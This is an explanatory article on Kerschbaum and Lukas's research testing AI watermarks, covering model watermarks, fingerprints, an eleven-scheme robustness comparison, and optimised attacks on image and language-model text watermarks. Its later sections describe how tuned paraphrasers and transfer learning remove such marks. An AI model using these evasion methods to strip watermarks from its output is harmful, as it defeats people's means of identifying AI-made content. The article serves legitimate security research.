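# Florian Kerschbaum, Nils Lukas and the testing of AI watermarks

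## The doctoral supervision and what watermark research tests

Florian Kerschbaum is a professor of computer science at the University of Waterloo in Canada who works on data security and privacy. From 2019 to February 2024 he supervised the doctorate of Nils Lukas, who has since moved to Abu Dhabi as an assistant professor at MBZUAI, the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. Part of their joint work concerns AI watermarks, which are hidden marks that help a company recognise a stolen copy of its AI model or help people recognise an image or text as AI-made. Other researchers had already proposed many such marks. Kerschbaum and Lukas also designed one, but most of their effort went into testing whether watermarks survive an opponent who tries to remove them.

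### The people and the thesis

Kerschbaum writes on his university page that he is interested in security and privacy across the data science life cycle, often using cryptography. He received a master's degree from Purdue University in 2000 and a doctorate from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology in 2010, and worked at the software company SAP from 2005 to 2016. The University of Waterloo hired him as an associate professor in 2017 and made him a full professor on 1 July 2022, according to the university's *Florian Kerschbaum awarded 2022 Faculty of Mathematics Golden Jubilee Research Excellence Award*. He belongs to its cryptography, security and privacy research group, CrySP. From 2019 to 2025 he held an industrial research chair in data security named after a Canadian research council and the Royal Bank of Canada.

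Lukas came to Waterloo in 2019 with a bachelor's and a master's degree from RWTH Aachen University. His curriculum vitae of December 2025 lists Kerschbaum as his only doctoral advisor (Lukas, 2025). After finishing his doctorate in February 2024, he interned for some months at Borealis AI, the Royal Bank of Canada's AI laboratory, and started at MBZUAI that August. He does not seem to have changed posts since, as his MBZUAI faculty page, *Nils Lukas*, still listed him as Assistant Professor of Machine Learning in September 2026.

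In his doctoral thesis, *Analyzing Threats of Large-Scale Machine Learning Systems* (2024), Lukas asked how to design and test security mechanisms for a model that many people use and a few want to misuse. The thesis collects five projects. One measures how much personal information language models leak from their training data. Another tests existing watermarks in image classifiers, models that sort pictures into categories. A third proposes a "fingerprint", an identifying trait that an owner extracts from a finished model without altering it. In the last two, Lukas builds a watermark for image generators and then attacks image watermarks.

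Alina Oprea of Northeastern University served as external examiner. N. Asokan and Yaoliang Yu, both from Waterloo's school of computer science, and Arie Gurfinkel, from its department of electrical and computer engineering, sat on the committee with Kerschbaum. The thesis won first place in the Faculty of Mathematics Doctoral Prize in April 2024. In September Lukas received the university's Alumni Gold Medal for his doctoral record and was a finalist for the Governor General's Gold Medal.

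### What the supervision produced

Lukas lists fifteen conference papers up to December 2025. Eleven appeared between 2020 and 2024, and Kerschbaum is a co-author of ten of those. Four of the ten are about watermarks:

- a 2021 workshop paper on one family of model watermarks, with Masoumeh Shafieinejad, another of Kerschbaum's doctoral students, as first author;
- the 2022 comparison of eleven schemes for marking image classifiers, with Edward Jiang and Xinda Li;
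- the 2023 watermark for image generators, by Lukas and Kerschbaum alone;
- the 2024 study of attacks on image watermarks, with Abdulrahman Diaa and Lucas Fenaux.

The 2021 fingerprinting paper is closely related to these. The other five joint papers deal with data poisoning and with computing on private data, which is nearer to the centre of Kerschbaum's field.

Kerschbaum did not co-author the eleventh paper, which is about leaked personal information. Lukas, who spent part of 2022 as an intern at Microsoft Research in Cambridge, wrote it with five co-authors. It still became the first of the thesis's five projects. So Lukas, while still a student, led work outside the group that a major security conference accepted, though it was on privacy rather than watermarks.

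Kerschbaum's name is not on any of the four conference papers from 2025, two of which concern watermarks, one for images and one for text. Nor is it on a workshop paper about the winning entry in a 2024 watermark-removal competition, or on two manuscripts then under review. One of the manuscripts deals with forgery, which means placing a provider's watermark on content that the provider's model did not generate. Kerschbaum is still connected to this work through Diaa, first author on the 2025 text paper. Diaa completed his master's degree under Kerschbaum in 2023, and Kerschbaum's page lists him as a current doctoral student.

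### Marks in models and marks in content

The word "watermark" comes from papermaking. *Watermark Forensics for Generative Models* (2026) recounts that around 1282, papermakers in Fabriano, Italy, sewed a figure of twisted wire onto the mould. The sheet came out thinner over the wire, so the design appeared when someone held the paper up to the light. It identified the maker and made forgery harder.

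In AI, such a mark can go in two places. A model watermark sits in the trained model itself and is meant to catch theft. The owner might train an image classifier to give particular odd answers to a small secret set of pictures. If a competitor's classifier gives the same odd answers, the owner has evidence that it is a surrogate model, a copy made either by altering the marked model or by training a new model on its answers.

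A content watermark is a signal in a model's output, meant to show that a picture or passage is AI-made. *MarkSec* (2026) describes one common design for text, in which a secret key sorts the candidate words at each step into "green" and "red" ones, and the generator is slightly more likely to choose green ones. Readers don't notice the difference, but a detector with the key can check whether the text contains more green words than chance would produce. Content watermarks are now reaching ordinary users. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that future Claude models would mark their text through imperceptible changes in word choice, as Bergmann (2026) reported in *LLM watermarks will be everywhere soon. Here’s what you need to know*.

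To check for a model watermark, the model's owner can often put questions of their own choosing to a suspected copy. Someone checking a photograph on a website for a content watermark has only the photograph, which a stranger requested and may since have edited. A content watermark therefore has to be recognisable in any good-quality item the model generates.

### The key and the detector

Lukas defines a watermarking method as having three parts. The first generates a watermarking key, the secret needed for detection. The second embeds a message in the model or its output. The third extracts any message it finds and compares it with the embedded one. Because editing can damage a message, the detector calculates the probability that an unmarked item would match at least as well by chance.

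Suppose the message is a string of 20 zeros and ones. An unmarked picture should match it in about 10 places by chance. The probability of 15 or more chance matches is about 0.021, and the probability of 14 or more is about 0.058. Lukas's thesis limits this probability to 0.05, so in this example the decision threshold, above which the detector declares a watermark, lies between 14 and 15 matches.

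The threshold also fixes the false positive rate, the share of unmarked items that the detector wrongly declares marked, at about 2 per cent. That may be tolerable when the result is one piece of evidence in a dispute over a single stolen model. But a platform that checked a million genuine photographs a day would wrongly label some 20,000 of them, so it would need a longer message or a stricter threshold. A stricter threshold makes the attacker's job easier, because fewer places need to be damaged for the watermark to go undetected. A figure for how often a watermark survives therefore means little without the false positive rate.

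### Robustness and the informed opponent

Anybody can destroy a watermark by destroying the thing that carries it. A picture blurred into grey has no watermark and no use either. Robustness therefore means that an attacker cannot remove the watermark without substantially damaging the model or the content. Lukas writes this as a condition on every possible removal attack:

Pr[the detector misses the watermark, and the quality is still high] < ε

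where ε is some small number. The word "every" causes the difficulty. One successful attack is enough to refute a claim of robustness, but no finite number of failed attacks can prove it, because somebody may think of a better one next year. Lukas concedes as much in the thesis about defences that rest on experiments alone. Defences with mathematical guarantees exist, he adds, but they often make the model much worse or assume an unrealistic opponent.

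The result of a watermark test depends heavily on which attacks the tester tries. A non-adaptive attacker does not know which watermarking method the provider uses, and can only apply general treatments, such as compressing a picture, and hope to damage the watermark more than the picture. An adaptive attacker knows how the method works but does not have the secret key.

A watermark test should give the attacker everything except the key, as people who test locks do. A burglar can buy the same model of lock as the one on a particular house, take it apart and practise on it for weeks, but the shop does not sell the key to that house. A fair test of the lock therefore gives a locksmith the same model and withholds only the key. If the locksmith has never seen the lock before, the test mostly measures how obscure the design is, and that protection ends once somebody publishes it. Cryptographers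 call this rule Kerckhoffs's principle. It suits watermarks well because researchers publish their methods, employees change jobs, and a company can usually replace a leaked key more easily than a leaked method.

In the announcement of a seminar that August, *How Robust is Watermarking for Deep Image Classifiers?*, Lukas (2023) reported that his own fingerprint withstood attackers who retrained a model from scratch on the original's outputs, but that an adaptive attacker could still evade it. He also wrote that claims of robustness for existing methods are often overstated. An adaptive test measures what a competent and motivated attacker could do, not how often real attackers will make that effort or what share of watermarks will disappear in everyday use.

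### When a watermark counts as a security measure

Kerschbaum gave his view to the press in the summer of 2023, after seven large AI companies had promised the White House to invest in watermarking. In the University of Waterloo's *Q and A with the experts*, he sets two conditions for a watermark to be useful for safety and security. It must be accessible, meaning people can test whether content is AI-generated, and somebody has to decide who those people are. It must also be reliable, meaning malicious actors cannot trivially remove it even if they are allowed to run the test.

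These conditions conflict, because anyone allowed to run the detector can also use it to check whether an attempt to remove the watermark has worked. Kerschbaum calls meeting both at once a significant technical challenge, and he says a skilled attacker can still remove a watermark. He says scientists have studied the question for decades without satisfactory answers: "We primarily rely on a trial-and-error approach."

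Kerschbaum's condition for reliability is milder than the definition in his student Lukas's thesis. Kerschbaum requires that removal not be trivial, whereas Lukas requires that no attack succeed while the quality stays high. A watermark that only a well-equipped specialist could remove would fail Lukas's test but might pass Kerschbaum's. By Kerschbaum's standard, the resources and skill an attack needs matter as much as whether it works.

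Even a more robust watermark would exist only if whoever generates the content cooperates by adding it, and someone who runs an unmarked model has no watermark to remove. The University of Waterloo's *The promise of watermarking AI content* (2023) concludes from this need for cooperation that watermarks may help to label benign uses of AI.

### Kerschbaum's part in the ideas

Ten joint papers in five years show that Kerschbaum worked with Lukas throughout the doctorate. He is listed last on all four watermarking papers, where computer scientists often put the head of a group. The author lists do not show who proposed the question, devised the attack or ran the experiments. The thesis does not show this either, because its statement of contributions lists the co-authors of each chapter but not what each of them did.

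There is some evidence that the topic came from the group. Kerschbaum had worked on watermarks long before he met Lukas. With six others, he wrote *Natural Language Watermarking* (Atallah, Raskin and colleagues, 2001), which describes a scheme for hiding a keyed mark in the sentence structure of a text. He is listed fifth, but the names after the first two are alphabetical, so his position doesn't indicate how much he contributed. The workshop paper with Shafieinejad also suggests that the topic came from the group. A preprint of it dates from June 2019, the year Lukas started, so the group was already attacking model watermarks then, in a project with a different student as first author.

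Other evidence suggests that particular ideas came from Lukas. In his thesis he explains that building a watermark by optimisation, in which a computer automatically searches for the best settings, gave him the idea of optimising the attack as well. A doctoral thesis has to present the work as the candidate's own, so this account deserves some caution, but it is specific and fits the order in which the papers appeared. In Waterloo's prize notices, Kerschbaum claims no more than an advisor's role. He credits Lukas with five first-author papers and a sixth as the supervisor of an undergraduate in the University of Waterloo's *PhD candidate Nils Lukas receives 2024 Mathematics Doctoral Prize’s top honour* (2024), and praises the fresh perspective of Lukas's insights in the university's *Nils Lukas receives Waterloo’s 2024 Alumni Gold Medal* (2024).

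Lukas praises Kerschbaum in turn. He calls his guidance and support crucial in the University of Waterloo's *2024 Math Doctoral Prize winners announced* (2024), and in his thesis he thanks him for help with challenges and for room to grow as a researcher. Such thanks are customary, and neither man names an idea that came from the other. The watermarking papers that Lukas has published since the move show that he can do this work without Kerschbaum as a co-author, but a student who keeps to the subject of his doctorate may be following his own interest, his advisor's, or one they formed together.

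## Controlled tests of watermarks in models

Kerschbaum attacked model watermarks before Lukas had published anything about them. *Attacks on Digital Watermarks for Deep Neural Networks* (Wang and Kerschbaum, 2019) targets the first such scheme, in which Uchida and colleagues hide a message in a neural network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The message does not make the network less accurate, but it shifts the statistical distribution of the weights. Wang and Kerschbaum showed that an outsider can use this shift to detect the watermark, work out the message's length, and write another message over it.

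### Attacks, a watermark and a fingerprint

The group next studied backdoor watermarks, where the owner trains a model to give odd answers to a few secret pictures. In *On the Robustness of the Backdoor-based Watermarking in Deep Neural Networks*, Shafieinejad, Wang, Lukas and colleagues (2019) reasoned that the secret pictures are outliers, so a surrogate model trained on the marked model's answers to ordinary pictures would not learn the odd answers.

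That is what happened in their experiments, and the attacker needed only unlabelled public pictures and the model's final answers. The designers of one backdoor scheme had expected that stealing a model would take far too many queries, citing an estimate of 100 per weight for a small network. At that rate, a network with 460,000 weights would take 46 million queries, but Shafieinejad and colleagues copied one of that size with 50,000. When the attacker also had the model's weights, a different attack was up to seventeen times faster.

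Kerschbaum also tried to build a better watermark. *RIGA* (Wang and Kerschbaum, 2019; published at a conference in 2021) again hid the message in the weights but added two helper networks. One is trained to distinguish marked weights from ordinary ones, and the marked model is trained until the helper no longer can. The other reads the message and is harder for an outsider to imitate than Uchida's simple formula. In one benchmark, a detector recognised marked weights more than 95 per cent of the time without this disguise but rarely more than 60 per cent with it, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. When attackers who knew everything except the key for reading the message tried to overwrite 256-bit messages, every bit remained readable.

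RIGA's designers acknowledge that its mark has no effect on the model's answers, so a new model trained on those answers will not carry the mark.

Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum (2019), in *Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples*, published at a conference in 2021, did without a mark altogether. They searched for slightly altered pictures that a model and its surrogates misread in the same way, but that independently trained models do not. To find them, the owner trains 18 surrogates and 18 independent models and gives each candidate picture a score:

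score = (share of surrogates that give the expected wrong answer) × (1 − share of independent models that give it)

Only pictures scoring at least 0.95 enter the fingerprint. This threshold is strict because the score drops to 17/18, or 0.944, if just one surrogate's output differs from the rest. The fingerprint scored 1.0 at telling retrained surrogates from independent models, compared with 0.63 for an earlier method, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect separation.

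Two attacks still defeated it. One was a form of training that makes models resistant to altered pictures. The other was transfer learning, in which the attacker takes a model already trained on other pictures and adapts it to the stolen task. In this test, the attacker did so with pictures like the owner's. Transfer learning was also a serious problem for watermarks.

### Eleven schemes and one attacker

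*SoK* (Lukas, Jiang and colleagues, 2021), short for "systematization of knowledge", put eleven watermarking schemes from nine earlier papers through the same tests. Until then, the designers of each watermark had mostly tested it alone, against a few attacks they chose. The paper appeared at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2022. Seven of the schemes put the mark in the model's answers to secret pictures, and three put it in the weights or the network's internal activity. The last, DAWN, works while the model is in service, giving false answers to a small share of a customer's questions and keeping a record of them.

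The group surveyed 29 ways of attacking a watermark. Some were known attacks, a few were new and designed against particular schemes, and others were ordinary model compression or retraining techniques that nobody had yet tried as attacks.

All of these tests used two collections of labelled images. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 small training images in ten classes, and ImageNet has 1.28 million larger images in a thousand classes. The models to be protected were right 94.2 per cent of the time on CIFAR-10 and 75.5 per cent on ImageNet.

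The attacker knew the owner's watermarking scheme and the network's architecture, but not the watermarking key or the scheme's settings, and had unlimited computing power. The attacker had a third of the training images for attacks that alter the marked model, and all of them, without labels, for attacks that train a new model.

Lukas and colleagues describe the contest as a game:

1. The defender receives an unmarked model and embeds a watermark in it.
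2. The attacker receives the marked model and makes a surrogate.
3. A random draw decides whether the defender now sees the surrogate or an unrelated, unmarked model.
4. The defender runs the detector, and the attacker wins if its verdict is right hardly more than half the time.

The game includes an unrelated model so that a detector cannot succeed by declaring every model marked. Such a detector would catch every surrogate, but it would also wrongly flag every unrelated model, so it would be right only half the time in this game.

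In the experiments, an attack succeeded if the match with the hidden message fell below the decision threshold and the surrogate was at most five percentage points less accurate than the marked model. An attack on the ImageNet model, which was 75.5 per cent accurate, could therefore succeed with a surrogate that was 70.5 per cent accurate.

### Setting the thresholds

None of the papers behind the eleven schemes gave a usable method for setting the decision threshold, so the group had to measure one for each scheme. They generated 100 random keys, each for a message of 100 bits, and checked how well unmarked models matched them by chance. They used 30 unmarked models for CIFAR-10 and 20 for ImageNet, which gave 3,000 and 2,000 comparisons. They then fitted a normal curve to the results and set the threshold at the value an unmarked model would exceed 5 per cent of the time.

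The thresholds differed widely between schemes. In the scheme named after its first author, Adi, the secret pictures are abstract images with random labels. With ten classes, an unmarked model should get about 10 labels in 100 right by luck, with a standard deviation of 3, which puts the 5 per cent limit near 15. The measured threshold was 0.1504. In Blackmarks, the detector only checks which of two groups of classes an answer belongs to, so an unmarked model matches far more often by luck, and the threshold was 0.6225. A scheme's threshold can also vary by task, and Adi's falls to 0.0066 on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes.

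To put all the schemes on one scale, Lukas and colleagues stretch the results so that every threshold lands on 0.5 and a perfect match stays at 1. If x is the measured match and θ the scheme's own threshold, their formula simplifies to:

rescaled match = 1 − 0.5 × (1 − x) / (1 − θ), or zero if that is negative

For example, a surrogate trained on CIFAR-10 that matches an Adi message in 30 per cent of places scores 1 − 0.5 × 0.70 / 0.8496 = 0.588, so the watermark is still there. Another that matches a Blackmarks message in 60 per cent of places scores 1 − 0.5 × 0.40 / 0.3775 = 0.470, so the watermark is gone. Someone comparing only the raw percentages would have thought the second surrogate was twice as well marked as the first.

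A false positive rate of 5 per cent favours the defender. A higher detection threshold would have made the watermarks easier to remove, so the choice of rate cannot explain why the schemes did badly.

### What the attacks removed

No scheme withstood every attack. On CIFAR-10, the best attacks removed each watermark while lowering the model's accuracy by less than one percentage point. On ImageNet, they lowered accuracy by up to two points for ten of the schemes and three for the scheme called Jia, which was the most resistant there.

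Attacks that only alter the images fed to the stolen model often weakened a mark without removing it. Attacks that alter the model itself removed every mark except Jia's on ImageNet. The most effective attacks trained a new model on the marked model's outputs, and the best of these was transfer learning. Two schemes survived it on ImageNet, so no single attack removed all eleven marks there. The group then combined transfer learning with another common training technique, which removed all eleven marks on both datasets.

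They also report that transfer learning alone defeated every scheme on CIFAR-10, but their table of individual attacks lists DAWN as surviving it. That makes this claim less secure than their other findings, although DAWN was still defeated by an attack designed specifically against it.

The experiments also show why watermarks should be tested against an attacker who adapts to them. Uchida's watermark withstood every model-altering attack except the one the group had designed around the way the owner reads the message. If the group had run only the existing attacks of that kind, the watermark would have looked safe against alteration. Two existing attacks designed against backdoor watermarks, one of them from the group's 2019 study, often only weakened those marks. An attack's stated purpose evidently doesn't reliably predict which watermarks it will remove, which is a good reason to run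 the whole set of attacks.

### Choosing the settings

Most schemes and attacks have adjustable settings, and a careless choice could make a good watermark look bad. Lukas and colleagues therefore treated the choice of settings as a zero-sum game between attacker and defender, where one side's gain is the other's loss. The attacker's score is the surrogate's accuracy if the attack succeeds and zero if it fails. They reported each result at what they call the Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices where neither side could do better by changing only its own.

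Their method gives one fixed setting for each side, and a stable pair of fixed settings does not always exist. Suppose the owner and the attacker have two settings each, with these invented scores for the attacker:

| | Owner picks A | Owner picks B |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker picks 1 | 90 | 0 |
| Attacker picks 2 | 0 | 90 |

If the owner picks A, the attacker prefers 1. The owner would then switch to B, the attacker to 2, and the owner back to A, repeating the cycle. An owner who commits to either setting concedes 90 if the attacker discovers the choice, but one who tosses a coin and keeps the result secret concedes 45 on average, whatever the attacker does. In the game's Nash equilibrium, both sides toss coins.

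So the fixed-choice method is better understood as a worst case for an owner who picks one setting and keeps it, and need not be an equilibrium. The distinction matters because the attacker in these experiments is not supposed to know the owner's settings. For every setting the group tried, some attack worked, but an attacker would not necessarily find the right one at the first attempt. An owner could gain something by choosing the settings at random and keeping them secret, like part of the key.

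I doubt that this would save any of the eleven schemes, though.

In the invented table, the attacker still gets away with the theft half the time. If one attack setting beats both of the owner's settings, choosing between them by coin toss does not help the owner.

### Guidelines and the toolbox

The group drew up a minimal checklist for anyone who wants to claim that a model watermark is robust:

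- Test on a small collection of pictures, on one with large pictures and on one with many classes (ImageNet covers the last two), and report how much data and how many true labels the attacker had.
- Explain how to derive the decision threshold, because without one nobody can refute the claim.
- List all the settings of the scheme and the attacks, and where there are several, judge the scheme at the equilibrium.
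- Check accuracy class by class.
- Report how long embedding and removal take compared with training a model from scratch.

The advice about classes came from an unexpected finding that with some schemes, including Jia, the marked model could stop recognising one whole class. On ImageNet this lowers overall accuracy by only about 0.1 per cent, so an owner who checked only the average would miss it.

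The advice about thresholds is harder to apply, because the group's method requires many unmarked models. For most schemes on ImageNet, the group could use 20 public ones. The owner of a model for an unusual task may have to train their own, and Lukas and colleagues concede that this limits the method's usefulness.

They also released their code as the Watermark-Robustness-Toolbox, which contains all eleven schemes and the attacks, along with the full results. It is still public on the code-sharing site GitHub, under the account dnn-security, which describes it as the paper's official implementation. Designers of a new watermark can use it to test against the same attacks as everyone else, instead of writing their own versions of them.

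### How far the results reach

The comparison covers only models that classify images, so it gives no direct evidence about watermarks in language models or image generators. The group chose by hand which settings to vary, so both schemes and attacks might have done better with settings they did not try. The Deepsigns scheme did not work on ImageNet as its designers had described it, and they had published no code, so the group changed the embedding procedure to get it running. Its failure on ImageNet is therefore partly a failure of the group's adaptation.

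Some of the schemes also failed against surrogate models trained from scratch, although the original papers for seven of the eleven do not specify whether robustness covers this attack. Wang and Kerschbaum had already pointed out that a watermark cannot survive this kind of theft if it leaves the model's answers unchanged. The ambiguity in the original papers does little to weaken the overall result, because attacks that only alter the marked model also removed nearly every watermark.

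The attacker's need for suitable data is a more serious limitation. On ImageNet, a successful attack that trained a new model needed at least 500,000 unlabelled pictures of the right kind. When the group trained from scratch on pictures from a different source, almost all the marks on CIFAR-10 survived, and on ImageNet the group could not produce an accurate surrogate model. An owner with rare training data, such as a hospital with unusual scans, may therefore be safer from these attacks than the main result suggests.

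Some designers had claimed robustness only against attackers with limited resources. Lukas and colleagues put no limit on the attacker's computing power, arguing that nobody has proved removal to be computationally hard and that it is cheap in practice. At $0.43 an hour, the cloud rate for the type of graphics processor they used, training an ImageNet model from scratch cost $43 for about 100 hours, while transfer learning cost about $10 for 23 hours.

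The reply is convincing for models of this size. The figures leave out the cost of gathering the pictures and of training the model that the attacker starts from, although the group could download such a model for free. They also show that the attacker saves only $33 in computing. The theft is worthwhile because the marked model labels over a million pictures that people would otherwise have to sort. These experiments don't show how the costs would compare for a model that takes millions of dollars to train.

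Lukas and colleagues do not conclude that protecting models is impossible, and they mention their own fingerprint as a promising alternative. But they had found that transfer learning defeats the fingerprint when the attacker has suitable pictures, and the attacker in the comparison has plenty. The fingerprint was not among the eleven schemes, so the comparison provides no evidence that it would have done better.

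Other work has mostly strengthened the case against existing model watermarks. *Evaluating the Robustness of Trigger Set-Based Watermarks Embedded in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) reached a similar conclusion about backdoor schemes. *Cracking White-box DNN Watermarks via Invariant Neuron Transforms* (2023) reported an attack on nine schemes that hide the mark inside the model. The attack made the hidden messages almost random, while the model worked as before. The attacker needed the model itself but did not need to know the training data or which scheme was used.

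Researchers are still looking for more robust watermarks, and *ChainMarks* (2025) proposes securing a model watermark with a cryptographic chain. Such a scheme can now be tested against the set of attacks published in 2022, but only as a starting point, because an adaptive attacker would design a new attack for the chain.

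## Controlled tests of watermarks in images and text

By 2023 Kerschbaum and Lukas had turned from stolen models to the threat of customers who use a provider's generator to make fake pictures and pass them off as real. Countering this threat required a content watermark, and they began by building one.

### A watermark for image generators

In *PTW*, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) marked image generators that others had already trained. PTW, short for pivotal tuning watermarking, copies a generator and adjusts the copy until all its pictures contain a hidden message but otherwise look almost exactly like the original's. A separate neural network reads the message and serves as the watermarking key.

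Earlier methods required training the generator from scratch, which could take over a month on one graphics processor. PTW took about half an hour and needed no training pictures. Lukas and Kerschbaum call this three orders of magnitude faster, but they leave out the two hours it takes, once, to train the network that reads the message. For a generator that takes 552 hours to train, PTW is about 1,100 times faster without those two hours and 220 times faster with them.

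They settled on messages of about 40 bits. The detector classed a picture as watermarked if it read at least 26 of the 40 bits correctly, which happens by chance in about 4 per cent of unmarked pictures. They measured picture quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares a set of generated pictures with a set of real ones, and where a lower score is better. On small portraits, a 40-bit message raised the FID by only about 0.3, from a little over 5.

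When attackers could only request pictures, none of the six treatments that Lukas and Kerschbaum tried removed the mark until the FID had risen to about 30, by which point the pictures were of little use. Attackers who had the generator itself could remove the mark with just 200 real, unmarked pictures, about 0.3 per cent of the training data. The FID then rose only from 5.40 to 5.47 for one generator and from 2.67 to 3.52 for another.

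This result is awkward because a mark built into the generator is most useful when the provider gives the generator away. A provider who keeps it on its own servers can mark each picture before releasing it. Lukas and Kerschbaum suggest a compromise in which a trusted third party runs the marked generator without tampering with the mark or monitoring what customers ask for.

### Attacks tuned by optimisation

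PTW had survived attacks by customers without access to the generator, but only six fairly general ones. In its next study, the group gave such customers much better attacks, but tested them on other people's watermarks and not on PTW.

The group designed the new attacks in its 2022 comparison of model watermarks by hand. In *Leveraging Optimization for Adaptive Attacks on Image Watermarks*, Lukas, Diaa and colleagues (2023) used a computer to search for attacks. Each possible attack's score rises with its chance of evading the detector and with the picture's similarity to the original, averaged over the keys a provider might have chosen. The attacker does not know the provider's key but can make practice keys with the published method, and the computer searches for the attack that scores best against them. The paper appeared at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2024.

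In the experiments, the provider used version 2.0 of Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, and the attacker used the weaker version 1.1. Three of the five watermarks, DWT, DWT-SVD and RivaGAN, were standard options with Stable Diffusion, and the other two, Tree-Ring and WDM, were recent research proposals. Ordinary treatments such as blurring and cropping could not remove the marks without spoiling the pictures. The tuned attacks cut detection to 0.8 per cent for DWT, 1.9 for DWT-SVD, 2.0 for WDM, 5.2 for Tree-Ring and 6.3 for RivaGAN, and automated measures of picture quality barely changed.

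The group had set each detector to a false positive rate of 1 per cent, so it would flag about ten in every 1,000 pictures that never had a watermark. After the attack, the DWT detector flagged about eight in every 1,000 watermarked pictures, and this rate of 0.8 per cent is no better than chance. The RivaGAN detector flagged about 63 in every 1,000, so some trace of that watermark survived, but almost 94 per cent of the pictures went undetected.

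The attacker tuned the attack on a single key for each method, and it still worked on the provider's keys. Lukas and colleagues call this a design flaw, since the choice of key seems to have made little difference. They argue that if the keys were random enough, an attack tuned to one should fail against another.

Their results only partly support this. The weaker of their two attacks did badly against WDM and RivaGAN. They attribute this to more random keys, but the stronger attack defeated both methods. It may have damaged the kind of detail in which these methods hide their marks, whatever the key. The stronger attack worked against DWT even before tuning, so the attacker needed no practice key there. More random keys might therefore help against some attacks and not others.

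The experiment favored the attacker in one respect, because both generators were versions of Stable Diffusion. If a company keeps its generator secret, attackers may have only a much poorer substitute. Lukas and colleagues say more research is needed on how different the two generators can be before the attacks stop working.

The 2.0 per cent result is for a simplified form of WDM, in which the group applied WDM's marking network to finished pictures. They did this because the full method its designers proposed requires retraining the generator, which the group estimated would take 150 to 1,000 days on one processor.

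In another respect, the experiment made the attacker's task harder, because the attacker had no access to the provider's detector. Lukas has since pointed out that a 2024 California law requires large services to offer the public a free detector for images, audio and video.

### Paraphrasing watermarked text

Diaa, Aremu and Lukas (2025) took the same approach to text in *Optimizing Adaptive Attacks against Watermarks for Language Models*, which Kerschbaum did not co-author. Abdulrahman Diaa was at Waterloo, and Toluwani Aremu and Lukas were at MBZUAI. The paper appeared at ICML, another leading machine learning conference.

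Lukas's thesis had required that no attack succeed while the quality stays "high", without fixing how high. The text paper puts a number on it. A watermark is (ε, δ)-robust if, for every way of paraphrasing marked text:

Pr[the detector misses the watermark, and the quality is above δ] < ε

Here δ is the lowest quality at which a paraphrase that evades the detector counts as a success, and ε is the largest share of successful attempts that the provider will tolerate. Suppose that δ is 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, ε is 0.05, and two attackers each paraphrase 1,000 marked texts. The first swaps words crudely and evades the detector 300 times, but the watermark passes because only 20 of those texts, or 2 per cent of the attempts, score at least 0.8. The second paraphrases carefully and evades the detector only 100 times, but 90 of those texts score at least 0.8, so the watermark fails with a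 success rate of 9 per cent.

The paper also states the condition in words. This version is stricter than the formula because it measures how often the detector misses a good paraphrase and excludes bad ones from the count. If the word-swapper produced only 100 good texts, the 20 misses would be 20 per cent of them, and the watermark would fail against the word-swapper too.

In the main test, the provider ran a version of Meta's Llama 2 language model with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The attacker tuned a version about half that size to paraphrase text. The test used four watermarks, and each detector had a false positive rate of 1 per cent. The paraphrases evaded detection at least 96.6 per cent of the time when the attacker knew the provider's method and tuned against it, and at least 94.3 per cent of the time when the attacker had tuned against a different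 method.

The detector still failed on longer texts. One of the watermarks could typically be detected in about 170 tokens (words or pieces of words) of marked text. But after 500 tokens of tuned paraphrase, 40 per cent of unmarked texts would look at least as suspicious as the typical paraphrased text. The whole attack took less than seven hours on one graphics processor and, according to the paper, cost no more than $10.

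### Knowing the method or optimising the attack

The gap between 96.6 and 94.3 per cent suggests that knowing the provider's exact method is worth little. A separate test on one watermark, with a provider's model of 70 billion parameters, shows what made the difference:

| Attack | Evaded detection |
|---|---|
| Simple changes, such as swapping words | under 20% |
| Llama 2 paraphraser, untuned | 61.8% |
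| ChatGPT-3.5 paraphraser, untuned | 86.1% |
| Llama 2 paraphraser, tuned against other watermarks | 90.9% to 97.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 paraphraser, tuned against this watermark | 97.3% |

Tuning the same small Llama model against the wrong watermark raised its evasion rate by 29 to 36 percentage points. The best of these attacks did slightly better than the Qwen attack, which was tuned against the right watermark but started from a different model. So most of the improvement came from optimisation.

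The attacker who did not know the method still knew something about similar ones, because tuning a paraphraser requires a watermark to practise on, and all four in the main test work by influencing the choice of individual tokens. Diaa and colleagues suggest that this similarity is why an attack on one carries over to the others. Keeping the method secret therefore gives a provider little protection if the method resembles a published one. A watermark that worked on some other principle might do better, but these results don't show whether it would.

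A provider could also catch more paraphrases by accepting more false alarms. With a false positive rate of 10 per cent, evasion fell to 80 per cent for one watermark and 77 per cent for another. But the detector would then wrongly flag a tenth of human-written texts, which few schools or publishers would tolerate.

### Who judges the quality

These evasion rates matter only if the paraphrases are still good, and mostly other AI models judged that. The main judge, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, graded each text out of 100 for accuracy, detail and correct language. Diaa and colleagues call such judges imperfect and noisy, and say more work is needed on how well they agree with people. A second judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, gave consistent results, but it is also a language model and could miss the same flaws as the first.

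I think the bigger problem is what the judge was asked.

Robustness is defined by comparing a paraphrase with the original text, but the main judge received only the paraphrase and the original prompt, so it could not detect omissions. In one of the paper's examples, a watermarked essay on *Don Quixote* mentions the windmills that Quixote takes for giants and the puppet play that he takes for real life. The untuned model's paraphrase keeps both details, while the tuned model's replaces them with general praise of the novel's themes.

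How much this matters depends on the attacker. A student who needs a passable essay, or a spammer, will not care that the windmills are missing. Somebody who needs an accurate technical summary might, and for them evasion probably has a bigger downside than the scores suggest.

### Withheld code and released code

Lukas and colleagues did not publish the code for their image attacks. They wrote that the attacks targeted academic systems, that attacking a real one would take substantial engineering, and that withholding the code made such an attack harder still. They offered to share the code on request, case by case. A year later, Diaa and colleagues publicly released their code and the tuned paraphrasers. They acknowledged the risk of misuse, but expected the benefit to people designing better watermarks to outweigh the harm.

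Both papers describe the use of watermarks as experimental, but they draw opposite conclusions from this. If anything, the case for caution was stronger by 2025, since Diaa and colleagues themselves mention that Google DeepMind and Meta had deployed watermarks. But the image paper had urged designers to test future watermarks against its attacks, which is difficult without the code.

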